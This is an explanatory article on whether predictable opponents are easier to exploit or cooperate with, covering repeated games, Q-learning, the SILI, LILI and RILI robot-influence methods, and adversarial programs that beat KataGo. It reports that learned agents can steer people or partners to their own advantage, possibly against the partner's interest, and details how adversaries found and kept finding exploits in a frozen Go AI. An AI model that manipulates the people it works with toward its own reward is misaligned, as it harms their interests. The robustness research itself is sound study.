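# Is a predictable opponent easier to exploit or to cooperate with?

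## What a steady opponent is, and what a best response does to it

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has long dealt with the value of being predictable. When two parties meet repeatedly, one may behave in a way the other can forecast. Sometimes this hurts the steady party, as when a goalkeeper always dives to the left and opponents shoot the other way. It can also help him, since a driver who never gives way may get the road to himself because others expect it and yield. Both sides benefit when a supplier always delivers on time. Computer scientists took up the question because programs that learn by trial and error often have to learn about each other, and a steady counterpart is much easier to learn than a changing one.

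### Strategies, payoffs and responses

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In a *repeated game*, players face the same game round after round. A *strategy* (or policy) is a rule for what a player does in each situation. A strategy may choose actions at random, which makes it a *mixed strategy*, and in a repeated game it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

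The *ego agent* is the agent whose learning and choices someone is designing or following, and the *opponent* is any other agent, whether it competes or cooperates. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) use "opponent" in the same way in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given opponent strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. A player that knows nothing about the opponent can still work out its own *security level*, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

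Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call a player a *follower* if it best-responds to the other side on the assumption that its own behaviour has no effect on them. A *leader* chooses its strategy first, taking the follower's response into account. The most a leader can earn this way is the *Stackelberg value* of the game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes it as the most that a fixed strategy can obtain against a strategic learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, note that this value is never below the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often above it. They also prove that a leader can earn nearly all of it against a large class of learning programs.

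### Why a learner needs the opponent to hold still

To play a best response, the ego agent has to know the opponent's strategy, or at least which actions earn the most reward against it, and it usually has to learn this. *Reinforcement learning*, the standard way for a program to learn from trial and error, models the world as a set of states, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for the rewards, and it assumes that neither rule changes over time. This model has no separate place for another agent, so designers treat the opponent as part of the environment. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021), for instance, treats the opponent's strategy as part of the rules that determine the next state and the reward. To the ego agent, a fixed opponent is then the same as any other unchanging part of the environment, such as a slot machine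 with fixed odds.

Q-learning, a widely used method of this type, keeps an estimate Q of the long-run payoff of each action in each state. After every round it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards what the agent has experienced:

Q ← (1 − α) Q + α (r + γ max Q′)

Here r is the payoff just received and max Q′ is the best estimate available in the next state. Both γ and α are between 0 and 1; γ is the weight on the future, and α sets how fast new experience overrides old. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates against a fixed opponent converge to the true values, and it ends up with a best response.

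If the opponent's strategy changes, the formula averages payoffs earned against different strategies. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the guarantees proved for a single learner then no longer hold. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) still lists this *non-stationarity* as one of two main obstacles for agents that learn separately. The other is that many games have several equilibria, some of them poor for everyone.

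In an air-hockey experiment in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), a robot striker shot pucks at an agent and after each shot moved its aim away from where the agent had just blocked. An agent that moved at random blocked 18 per cent of the shots. A standard learner that took no account of the changes ended up guarding one half of the table and blocked 44 per cent. A learner that modelled how the striker's aim depended on the previous round blocked 91 per cent. The striker kept changing in all three cases, so the standard learner was held back by not knowing the rule behind the changes. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded their robot for keeping its partner's strategy from changing.

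### Three ways of being predictable

An opponent is *stable* if it follows the same strategy from one interaction to the next, and *predictable* if others can forecast its behavior accurately. The air-hockey striker was predictable but not stable.

The simplest predictable opponent plays the same action every round. An opponent who plays a fixed mixture is also predictable, but in a more limited way. If they toss a coin each round to choose an action, you can predict only the odds, not the next move.

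A player who follows a fixed conditional rule can still act differently from round to round. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy because its actions depend on past moves, not on the round number. Responding well to such a rule requires planning ahead, since each action affects the opponent's next reply.

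An opponent may also follow a known learning rule. Its strategy changes with experience, but anyone who knows the rule and the history can calculate the change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this with a function that takes the history so far and returns a strategy; for an opponent that does not adapt, the function always returns the same strategy. Deng and colleagues study *mean-based* learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Each action's running total is essentially all one needs to predict such a learner's next move.

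Conditional rules and learning rules differ in degree. Both are fixed rules that turn a history into an action, but a learning program uses a long history, while tit-for-tat uses only the last round. This difference matters in practice because the best response to tit-for-tat takes a few lines of arithmetic, while the best response to a learner can be infeasible to compute even when the rule is fully known. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient program can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan. Their result holds for games in which the players' interests need not be opposed. It relies on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

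### Four games and their steady players

Four small games show how much the effect of being steady depends on the payoffs. Each table lists the row player's payoff first. The payoffs come from Littman and Stone, except in matching pennies. Littman and Stone also ran Q-learning programs against steady players for 30,000 rounds and averaged the results of the last 5,000. The programs took a random action one round in ten to keep exploring.

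**Matching pennies.** Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A row player who always shows heads loses every round, because the opponent always shows tails. If the row player shows heads in 60 per cent of rounds, the opponent still does best by always showing tails, but the row player's average loss falls to 0.2 a round (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2). Only an even mixture brings the average loss down to zero, which is both the security level and the Stackelberg value. A player who mixes evenly is as stable as one who always shows heads, but an opponent who knows the strategy in full gains nothing from it.

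**Stag hunt.** Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Littman and Stone call this game "assurance".

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a player who always hunts stag, the opponent gets 3 by hunting stag too and 2 by hunting hare, so it hunts stag and both get their best outcome. Without such a player, the obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. If q is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag yields 3q on average and hunting hare yields 1 + q, so stag is the better choice only when q is above one half. Pairs of Littman and Stone's simplest learners, each unsure of the other, averaged 1.43. A player who hunted stag in every round averaged 2.85 against the same learner, and fell 0.15 short of 3 only because the learner sometimes hunted hare at random. Steadiness helps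 only if the action is the right one, since a player who always hunts hare is just as easy to learn but holds both sides to 1.

**Chicken.** Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight on.

| | Yield | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Go straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

An opponent that has learned that the other driver never yields gets 1.5 for yielding and 1 for crashing, so it yields. The stubborn driver then earns 3.5, the highest payoff in the game. In the simulations it earned 3.37, again short of the maximum because of random moves. If a driver always yields, the opponent goes straight to get 3.5 instead of 3, and the yielding driver gets 1.5. Stubbornness helps here only against someone who adapts, since two drivers who never yield get 1 each for as long as both keep it up.

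In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who always cooperates earns 0 per round, because the opponent earns 5 by defecting each time. A player who always defects earns 1. In a single round, a leader cannot earn more than 1, because the follower defects whatever the leader does.

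Tit-for-tat avoids the limit because it commits its user to a rule for replying to the opponent's moves. The opponent can cooperate throughout and earn 3 a round, defect throughout and earn 5 once and 1 in every later round, or alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. If the opponent values each round at γ times the one before, these options are worth 3/(1 − γ), 5 + γ/(1 − γ) and 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation beats constant defection when γ exceeds one half, and beats alternation when γ exceeds two thirds. An opponent with γ above two thirds therefore cooperates, and the tit-for-tat player earns 3 a round.

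An opponent needs memory as well as patience to learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Littman and Stone's two programs gave future payoffs the same weight (γ = 0.9), but one stored its own previous action and the other had no memory. Tit-for-tat earned an average of 2.95 against the program with memory. It earned 1.38 against the other, with wide variation between runs, because that program could not connect a punishment with the defection that caused it.

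A learner can also fail by measuring success the wrong way. A *no-regret* learner aims to average at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) gives an example of twenty rounds against tit-for-tat, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Constant cooperation averages 0.6 and constant defection 0.24. Yet the defector has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to each move tit-for-tat made, while the cooperator has a lot of regret. The measure ignores how tit-for-tat would have moved if the learner had played differently.

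The dilemma also shows how a learner can be misled when its opponent switches strategy. In an example from Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the opponent at first cooperates at random in a quarter of the rounds. With the payoffs above, defecting against it earns 2 a round on average and cooperating earns 0.75, so the learner rightly settles on defection. The opponent then changes to tit-for-tat. Defection now earns 1 a round and sustained cooperation would earn 3, but a learner that tries cooperating for a single round gets 0, because tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, which was defection. Defection therefore still seems better to the learner.

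### When a response counts as exploitation

In the ordinary moral sense, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from a chess player exploiting a gap in the other side's defence, which nobody condemns. It also separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than she was before and than she was entitled to be, from exploitation that benefits both parties but on unfair terms. For games, exploitation can be defined more neutrally as profiting from an opponent's behaviour while leaving it worse off than a stated baseline. Three baselines are common, and whether an opponent counts as exploited often depends on which one is used.

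The strictest standard counts a player as exploited only if they earn less than their security level, the payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. By this standard, the player who always shows heads is exploited, since they get −1 when they could guarantee 0, and so is the player who always cooperates in the dilemma, who gets 0 when they could guarantee 1. A true best responder is never exploited in this sense, because they could always choose the cautious strategy that guarantees their security level, and their best response earns at least as much.

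Another baseline is what the victim would have earned if the other party had not set out to change its behaviour. This is closer to what people mean by harm, but it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. In chicken, pairs of Littman and Stone's simplest learners averaged 2.45. A learner that meets a driver who never yields ends up with about 1.5, which is its security level and roughly one point less than it would have earned against another learner. Whether the stubborn driver exploits the learner therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

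Mutual cooperation is the most demanding baseline, though it doesn't apply to matching pennies, where the players have nothing to cooperate on. It shows unfair bargains that the other two baselines miss. Crandall considers a prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only every second round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the full-time cooperator averages 1.5 and the part-time one 4. Both do better than the 1 each they would get from mutual defection, but the full-time cooperator gets only half of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

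## A robot trained to keep its partner's behaviour steady

In all four games the steady player chose to be steady. An agent can also try to make the other player steady, so that the agent has less to learn. Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI). In their beach volleyball example, the ball drops midway between two teammates, and either could go for it. One player could learn exactly how the partner's choice shifts from rally to rally, but it is much simpler to take a clear step back every time, so that the partner gets used to going for the ball. The player then has to learn to play with only one kind of partner.

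### How SILI works

SILI divides time into interactions, such as rallies or encounters on the road, each with a fixed number of time steps. The opponent keeps one strategy, z, throughout an interaction and may change it before the next. Three rules govern interaction number j:

- T(s′ | s, a, zʲ) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the ego agent takes action a.
- R(s, a, zʲ) is the ego agent's reward for the task.
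- Tᶻ(zʲ⁺¹ | zʲ, τʲ) is the probability of the opponent's next strategy, where τʲ is the record of the ego agent's states, actions and rewards in interaction j.

The ego agent knows none of these rules and never observes z. This model is a *hidden-parameter Markov decision process*, in which the hidden parameter, z, determines which reinforcement-learning problem the agent currently faces. Because the opponent's next strategy depends on τ, the ego agent can influence it.

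Wang and colleagues call two consecutive strategies *pairwise ε-stable* if the distance between them, d(zʲ⁺¹, zʲ), is less than a small tolerance ε. An agent that keeps every consecutive pair this close faces almost the same problem each time. But the definition compares only consecutive strategies, so a strategy that drifted by slightly less than ε after each interaction would always meet it and could still end up far from where it began. Wang and colleagues suggest that later work might measure change over a longer window.

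To measure the distance, the agent needs an estimate of z, which SILI gets from two neural networks. The *encoder* turns the record of one interaction into a short list of numbers that represents the opponent's strategy in the next. The *decoder* takes this list, plus a state and an action from that next interaction, and predicts the resulting reward and state. Training adjusts both networks to make these predictions as accurate as possible. The strategies don't need labels, because the decoder can predict well only if the encoder's output captures the parts of the opponent's strategy that affect the ego agent.

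In most of the experiments, the encoder sorted strategies into categories. The distance between two consecutive strategies was 0 if they fell into the same category and 1 otherwise. Wang and colleagues found this signal more consistent than distances on a continuous scale, which were noisy.

The agent's reward combines the task with the stability of the opponent:

R_total = (1 − β) R_task + β R_stable, where R_stable = −d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹)

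The weight β sets the balance between the task and stability, from 0 (only the task counts) to 1 (only stability counts). The agent maximises the discounted total reward over many interactions, so it can learn to take an action that lowers its reward now if the opponent's next strategy leads to higher rewards later. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5. When they varied it in one of their tasks, the task reward was highest for values between roughly 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range the agent did not learn to keep the opponent's strategy steady, and above it the agent neglected the task. They also found that changing β during training worked well, so that the agent first learns to steady the opponent and then concentrates on the task.

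### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in four versions of a circle task and in three other tasks. In each, the ego agent can make the opponent repeat its strategy.

| Task | The ego agent's aim | What makes the opponent repeat its strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | Get close to an unseen target on a circle | Finishing outside the circle |
| **Driving** | Pass a slower car that changes lanes | Moving into the left lane early |
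| **Reaching** | Move a robot arm to the one of three places that the opponent has in mind | Finishing with the arm above a set height |
| **Speaker-listener** | Go to the place that the speaker's message refers to | Passing near the speaker |

The researchers compared SILI with five other learners. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard reinforcement-learning method that SILI builds on, has no model of the opponent. Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), the method that blocked 91 per cent of shots at air hockey, models the opponent's changes but gets no reward for preventing them. A surprise-minimising learner (SMiRL) is rewarded for reaching familiar states. "Stable" is SILI with β = 1, and an "oracle" observes the opponent's true strategy.

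In the basic circle task, the target jumps to the next of three places if the agent finishes inside the circle and stays put if it finishes outside. SILI learned to finish just outside and earned as much as the oracle, which could see each new place and so didn't need to hold the target still. With eight places, SILI also beat the other methods. In an uneven version, the agent starts near two places where the target won't stay and farther from one where it will. SILI settled on the farther place, while the other baselines kept chasing the target between the nearer two.

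In the driving task, a hazard blocks the middle of three lanes. If the ego agent moves left early enough for the other driver to react, that driver goes right in the next interaction. Otherwise, the other driver cuts into whichever lane the ego agent last used to pass. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. The reaching task represents a robot waiter that has to withdraw its arm to avoid intimidating a diner. SILI again did about as well as the oracle in this task.

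The most surprising result came from the speaker-listener task, where SILI earned clearly more reward than the oracle. The speaker knows which of three places is the goal and tells the listener using a code that links places to messages. The code keeps changing at random, sometimes from one time step to the next, unless the listener passes near the speaker. SILI used no encoder in this task, because the agent could observe whether the code had changed, though not what the code was.

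The oracle could see the code but still had to learn what each message meant under it. If the speaker has three messages and uses a different one for each place, there are six possible codes, and so 18 combinations of code and message to learn. An agent that holds the speaker to one code has only three messages to learn. The oracle could have taken the same detour past the speaker, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as SILI. Its disadvantage was having more to learn first. The comparison is a little uncertain because Wang and colleagues' appendix describes the oracle as observing the opponent's position, which would hardly help when the speaker never moves.

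Taking the detour past the speaker lowers the agent's task reward, which is higher at each time step the closer the agent is to the goal. SILI began to take the detour after about 250 interactions and kept doing so while it learned the code. LILI found the detour at around interaction 1,250, but its task reward fell and it soon stopped taking it. LILI had no stability reward to offset the loss during the time it would have needed to learn the code. Most of the other baselines went to a point midway between the three places.

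### When holding the opponent still pays

In an example with invented payoffs, an opponent alternates between strategies A and B. An ego agent that always recognises the current strategy earns 10 against A and 6 against B, an average of 8 a round, while one that guesses averages 4. The agent can instead hold the opponent at B, which reduces its payoff there from 6 to 5 a round. This is better than guessing but worse than perfect tracking.

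Holding earns 1 more per round than guessing and 3 less than tracking, so the better choice depends on how long tracking takes to learn. Suppose the agent earns 4 per round while it learns, and needs 100 rounds to learn to hold the opponent but 1,000 to learn to track it. After T rounds, with T above 1,000, a holding agent has earned 5T − 100 and a tracking agent has earned 8T − 4,000. The tracking agent catches up at round 1,300 and is ahead after that.

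The stability reward can also keep an agent from switching to tracking once it has learned how. If each change of strategy lowers the stability reward by 1, holding scores 5(1 − β) per round and tracking scores 8(1 − β) − β. At β = 0.5, tracking still scores higher, 3.5 to 2.5. When β is above 0.75, holding scores higher, and the agent will keep the opponent at B permanently even though tracking would score higher on the task. Lowering β over time avoids this.

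Wang and colleagues give a condition under which stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run. There has to be a strategy zᵏ that the opponent can be brought to keep, and it has to be worth at least as much to the ego agent as any other strategy z:

V*(s₁, zᵏ) ≥ V*(s₁, z)

Here V* is the most the ego agent can earn from the starting state s₁. The example fails this condition because the agent can hold the opponent only at B, and A is worth more. If it could hold the opponent at A by giving up the same amount of reward, it would earn 9 a round, more than even perfect tracking would earn.

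If A and B were both worth 10, neither would be better, but holding would earn 9 after its penalty and tracking would earn 10. The condition therefore rules out a loss only if holding has no penalty or V* already includes it.

Most of the seven tasks meet the condition by design, because Wang and colleagues mainly chose settings in which all the opponent's strategies are worth the same to the ego agent. The agent therefore loses little by settling on one. The uneven circle is the exception, because the nearer places are worth more and the target will not stay there. SILI still did better than the methods that failed to track the target, just as 5 beats 4 in the example.

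The experiments do not show whether the opponent gains or loses, because every opponent follows a script and only the ego agent has a reward. Without a payoff for the opponent, none of the three baselines for exploitation can be applied. The scenarios behind the tasks suggest different answers. Volleyball partners win or lose together, and two drivers who settle on separate lanes both avoid a crash, but the circle task comes from games of pursuit, in which a real target would try to get away. SILI's encoder captures only what affects the ego agent's own states and rewards, so an agent could hold a partner to a strategy that is bad for the partner without detecting this.

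### Following the changes instead

LILI uses the same kind of encoder and decoder as SILI but maximises only the task reward, summed over many interactions. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* tested it in another circle task, in which the unseen target moves clockwise after each interaction if the agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. LILI learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, and it earned almost as much reward as an oracle. A simpler version of LILI, which considered only the current interaction, reached the target accurately but had to follow it to distant parts of the circle. SILI's stability reward would not have helped here, because the target moves the same distance in either direction.

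LILI influenced its opponent at air hockey too. It earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left, and it got the striker to aim left 41 per cent of the time. Against the simpler version, the striker aimed left, right and centre equally often. The average reward per shot rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

Following an opponent gets harder as the opponent's rule becomes more complicated, which supports Wang and colleagues' case for stabilising. In a variant of the circle task, the target's direction depended on where the agent had finished in most of the last N interactions. LILI's average reward was −0.72 when N was 1, −1.74 when N was 5 and −4.49 when N was 11. That last score was little better than the −5.16 averaged by SAC, which doesn't model the target. Random noise did less damage, with LILI averaging about −1.7 even when the noise was as large as the target's steps.

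LILI also discounts future rewards, which can make it settle too early. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) introduced FURTHER, a method that maximises an agent's average reward over the long run, once the other agents' learning has settled into a lasting pattern. It was tested on a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. FURTHER's opponent was a Q-learning program that started out preferring Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the opponent's estimate of the reward for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. From then on FURTHER earned 2 a round, its best result, while LILI often settled for Stravinsky.

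Discounting explains the difference. If the less-liked concert gives a reward of 1 a round, as it usually does in this game, going along with the opponent is worth 1/(1 − γ), while holding out for n rounds and then getting 2 a round is worth 2γⁿ/(1 − γ). Holding out is better only if γⁿ is above one half, which allows a wait of up to six rounds at γ = 0.9 and up to 68 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will accept any finite wait. Raising γ towards 1 did not solve LILI's problem, because its learning became unstable.

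In this game the ego agent kept its behaviour the same while the opponent changed, the reverse of what happens in SILI. Kim and colleagues also tested FURTHER in a contest where simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring. FURTHER won 60.6 per cent of its matches against LILI and 63.9 per cent against a learner that assumed its opponent's strategy was fixed. They did not test FURTHER against SILI.

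Surprise minimisation has more in common with SILI, because it also rewards an agent for making its surroundings predictable. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) sets the reward for reaching a state s to log p(s), where p(s) is the state's estimated probability given the states the agent has already seen in that episode. In surroundings that keep changing on their own, this can produce useful behaviour without any task reward. Agents trained this way learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. The surprise reward can also be added to a task reward, much like SILI's stability term. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that a weight of about 0.12 worked best in a simulated energy task, and that energy use became more consistent.

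But an opponent can keep switching strategies even when the states are familiar. If it uses two strategies equally often, each has a probability of about one half given the past, and so scores log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the same whether the opponent alternates, switches at random or plays one strategy for a long time and then the other. SILI's measure counts each switch, so it distinguishes a single change from constant switching. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the surprise-minimising learner often failed to steady the opponent.

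### Partners who change their rules, and people

SILI's original partners were all simulated, and each followed a single script throughout training. Wang and colleagues left tests with people to later work. LILI had already been tested against one person, an expert air-hockey player who took 40 shots at each of two robots. The robot using the simpler version of LILI blocked 29, and the one using SAC blocked 18. Full LILI was too brittle for this test because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and missed when a person's shots were imperfect.

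SILI did badly with people. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, had a robot arm push four coloured blocks towards a person, who then stacked them into a tower. The robot got a higher reward the closer the tower came to a target order that the person did not know. It could influence the order by pushing some blocks nearer than others, since people chose blocks according to distance. Eighteen people each built 35 towers with either SILI or the paper's own method, RILI-Transfer. RILI-Transfer learned to space the blocks so that people built the right tower. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance. With no cue to follow, people stacked them at random, and the robot's reward went up and down.

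The difference over the last five towers was statistically significant, but the study was small, and the test appears to have treated each person's five towers as independent results, which would overstate the certainty. Parekh and colleagues also told participants which order to build in (from the top down, for example), because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise. SILI's failure is still easy to understand, because it assumes that every partner reacts to the robot by the same rule, while these participants followed different instructions and did not follow them exactly.

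In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) tested that assumption in simulation. After each interaction, there was a 1 per cent chance that the partner would switch to a different rule for choosing its strategy. Their method, RILI, infers the current rule from the last few interactions, and it performed almost as well as an oracle. SILI and LILI performed much closer to SAC. In a version with about 300 rules over 30,000 interactions, they did no better than a robot that always goes to the centre of the circle.

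SILI was also at a disadvantage in these simulations because it was rewarded for keeping the target still, which most of the rules made impossible. In the circle task, only one of the four rules gave the agent a way to do this. In the version with 300 rules, none did, because the target ignored the agent and moved by a fixed step each time. SILI did worse than RILI even under the one rule that allowed the target to be held, so the shifting rules also seem to have hurt its performance.

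Parekh and Losey left SILI out of their two studies with people because it had done worse than LILI in pilot tests with simulated humans and because the tasks required people to keep changing their strategies. In the first study, 22 people played a computer version of tag for a total of 15,000 rounds with each method, and RILI caught them 37 per cent more often than LILI. RILI also got people to hide more often in the half of the circle nearer its starting point. It did this without making them stay in one place, so a robot can influence people to its advantage while their behaviour keeps changing.

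In the second study, 11 people each chose one of five blocks in every round, and the robot tried to pick the same one. LILI chose the middle block 86.7 per cent of the time, although its partners chose it in only 33.6 per cent of rounds. The middle is the safest choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner, because it is never very far from the right block. RILI picked the right block more often than LILI with 10 of the 11 people.

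People can also change their rule in response to the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports driving experiments in which people at first yielded to a robot car but learned over repeated encounters to ignore or avoid it.

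## Fixed Go and poker players, and opponents trained to beat them

SILI's robots had to work to keep a partner's strategy steady, but a trained game-playing program follows the same strategy in every game until its developers release a new version. In a zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses, so the best response to such a program is the one that leaves it with the worst result.

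### How an adversary beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo dates from 2019 and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

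The attackers had gray-box access, which means they could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not see its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. The network did not change throughout, so KataGo could not learn from its losses.

The new program, called the adversary, trained on games against the frozen copy. It learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

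Training the first adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

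The patch did not help KataGo against a second adversary trained against the patched program. Training this adversary took 2,223 processor-days, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training took.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the patch | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
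| 1 million visits, without the patch | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, without the patch | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by playing better Go.

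People can exploit the same flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo.

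The baseline in this section is the security level, which in Go is at least an even score on average if the players use perfect play and draw lots for who moves first. KataGo won fewer than 3 per cent of its games. It could not have switched to a cautious strategy that guaranteed an even score, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. But a human who had lost a ring of stones this way would watch for the same attack in the next game, which a frozen program cannot do.

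### Attempts to defend the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. The adversary now had the fixed strategy, and KataGo had learned to beat it. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

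*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo. A retrained adversary won 65 per cent of games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used a new trick to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting, but did worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. Another adversary then used a larger ring to win 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

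The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the latest KataGo. This made KataGo harder to beat, but new adversaries could still beat it. The final KataGo defeated every earlier adversary. But the last adversary, trained against that final version with about a quarter as much computing, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

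As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, might misjudge large groups. The new program won two of three games against professionals but lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained ring adversary at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

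The defences worked well against any fixed attack, and teaching KataGo to stop an attack took far less computing than finding one. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a program could keep updating while opponents look for its weaknesses, so that they no longer have a fixed target.

In the version of their study published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker who adapts to it. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later networks would do.

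### A fixed strategy that is safe to publish

A fixed strategy is dangerous only if it has a flaw. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the *exploitability* of a player's strategy σ₁ as

ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of [v − u(σ₁, σ₂)]

Here u(σ₁, σ₂) is the player's average payoff when the opponent uses σ₂, and v is the *value of the game*, the player's payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, v is also the player's security level, so exploitability is how far the worst possible opponent can push the player's average payoff below that level.

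An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero. By definition, the opponent's equilibrium strategy earns as much as possible against it, and because the opponent's gain is the player's loss, no other strategy can push the player below v. The player can publish the whole strategy without becoming exploitable, as with the even mixture in matching pennies. A poker opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs with each hand still cannot see the player's cards. The player can lose a hand or a whole evening, but does not lose on average, because two-player poker has a value of zero when the players take turns in each seat.

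In large games, an exact equilibrium may be infeasible to compute. In Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, *StratFormer* (2026) reports a computed strategy with an exploitability below one millionth. But the version of Texas hold'em that Johanson and colleagues studied has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, so they treated similar hands as identical and solved a smaller game. In Go, exploitability is impossible to calculate directly, and the adversaries' wins give only a lower bound on KataGo's.

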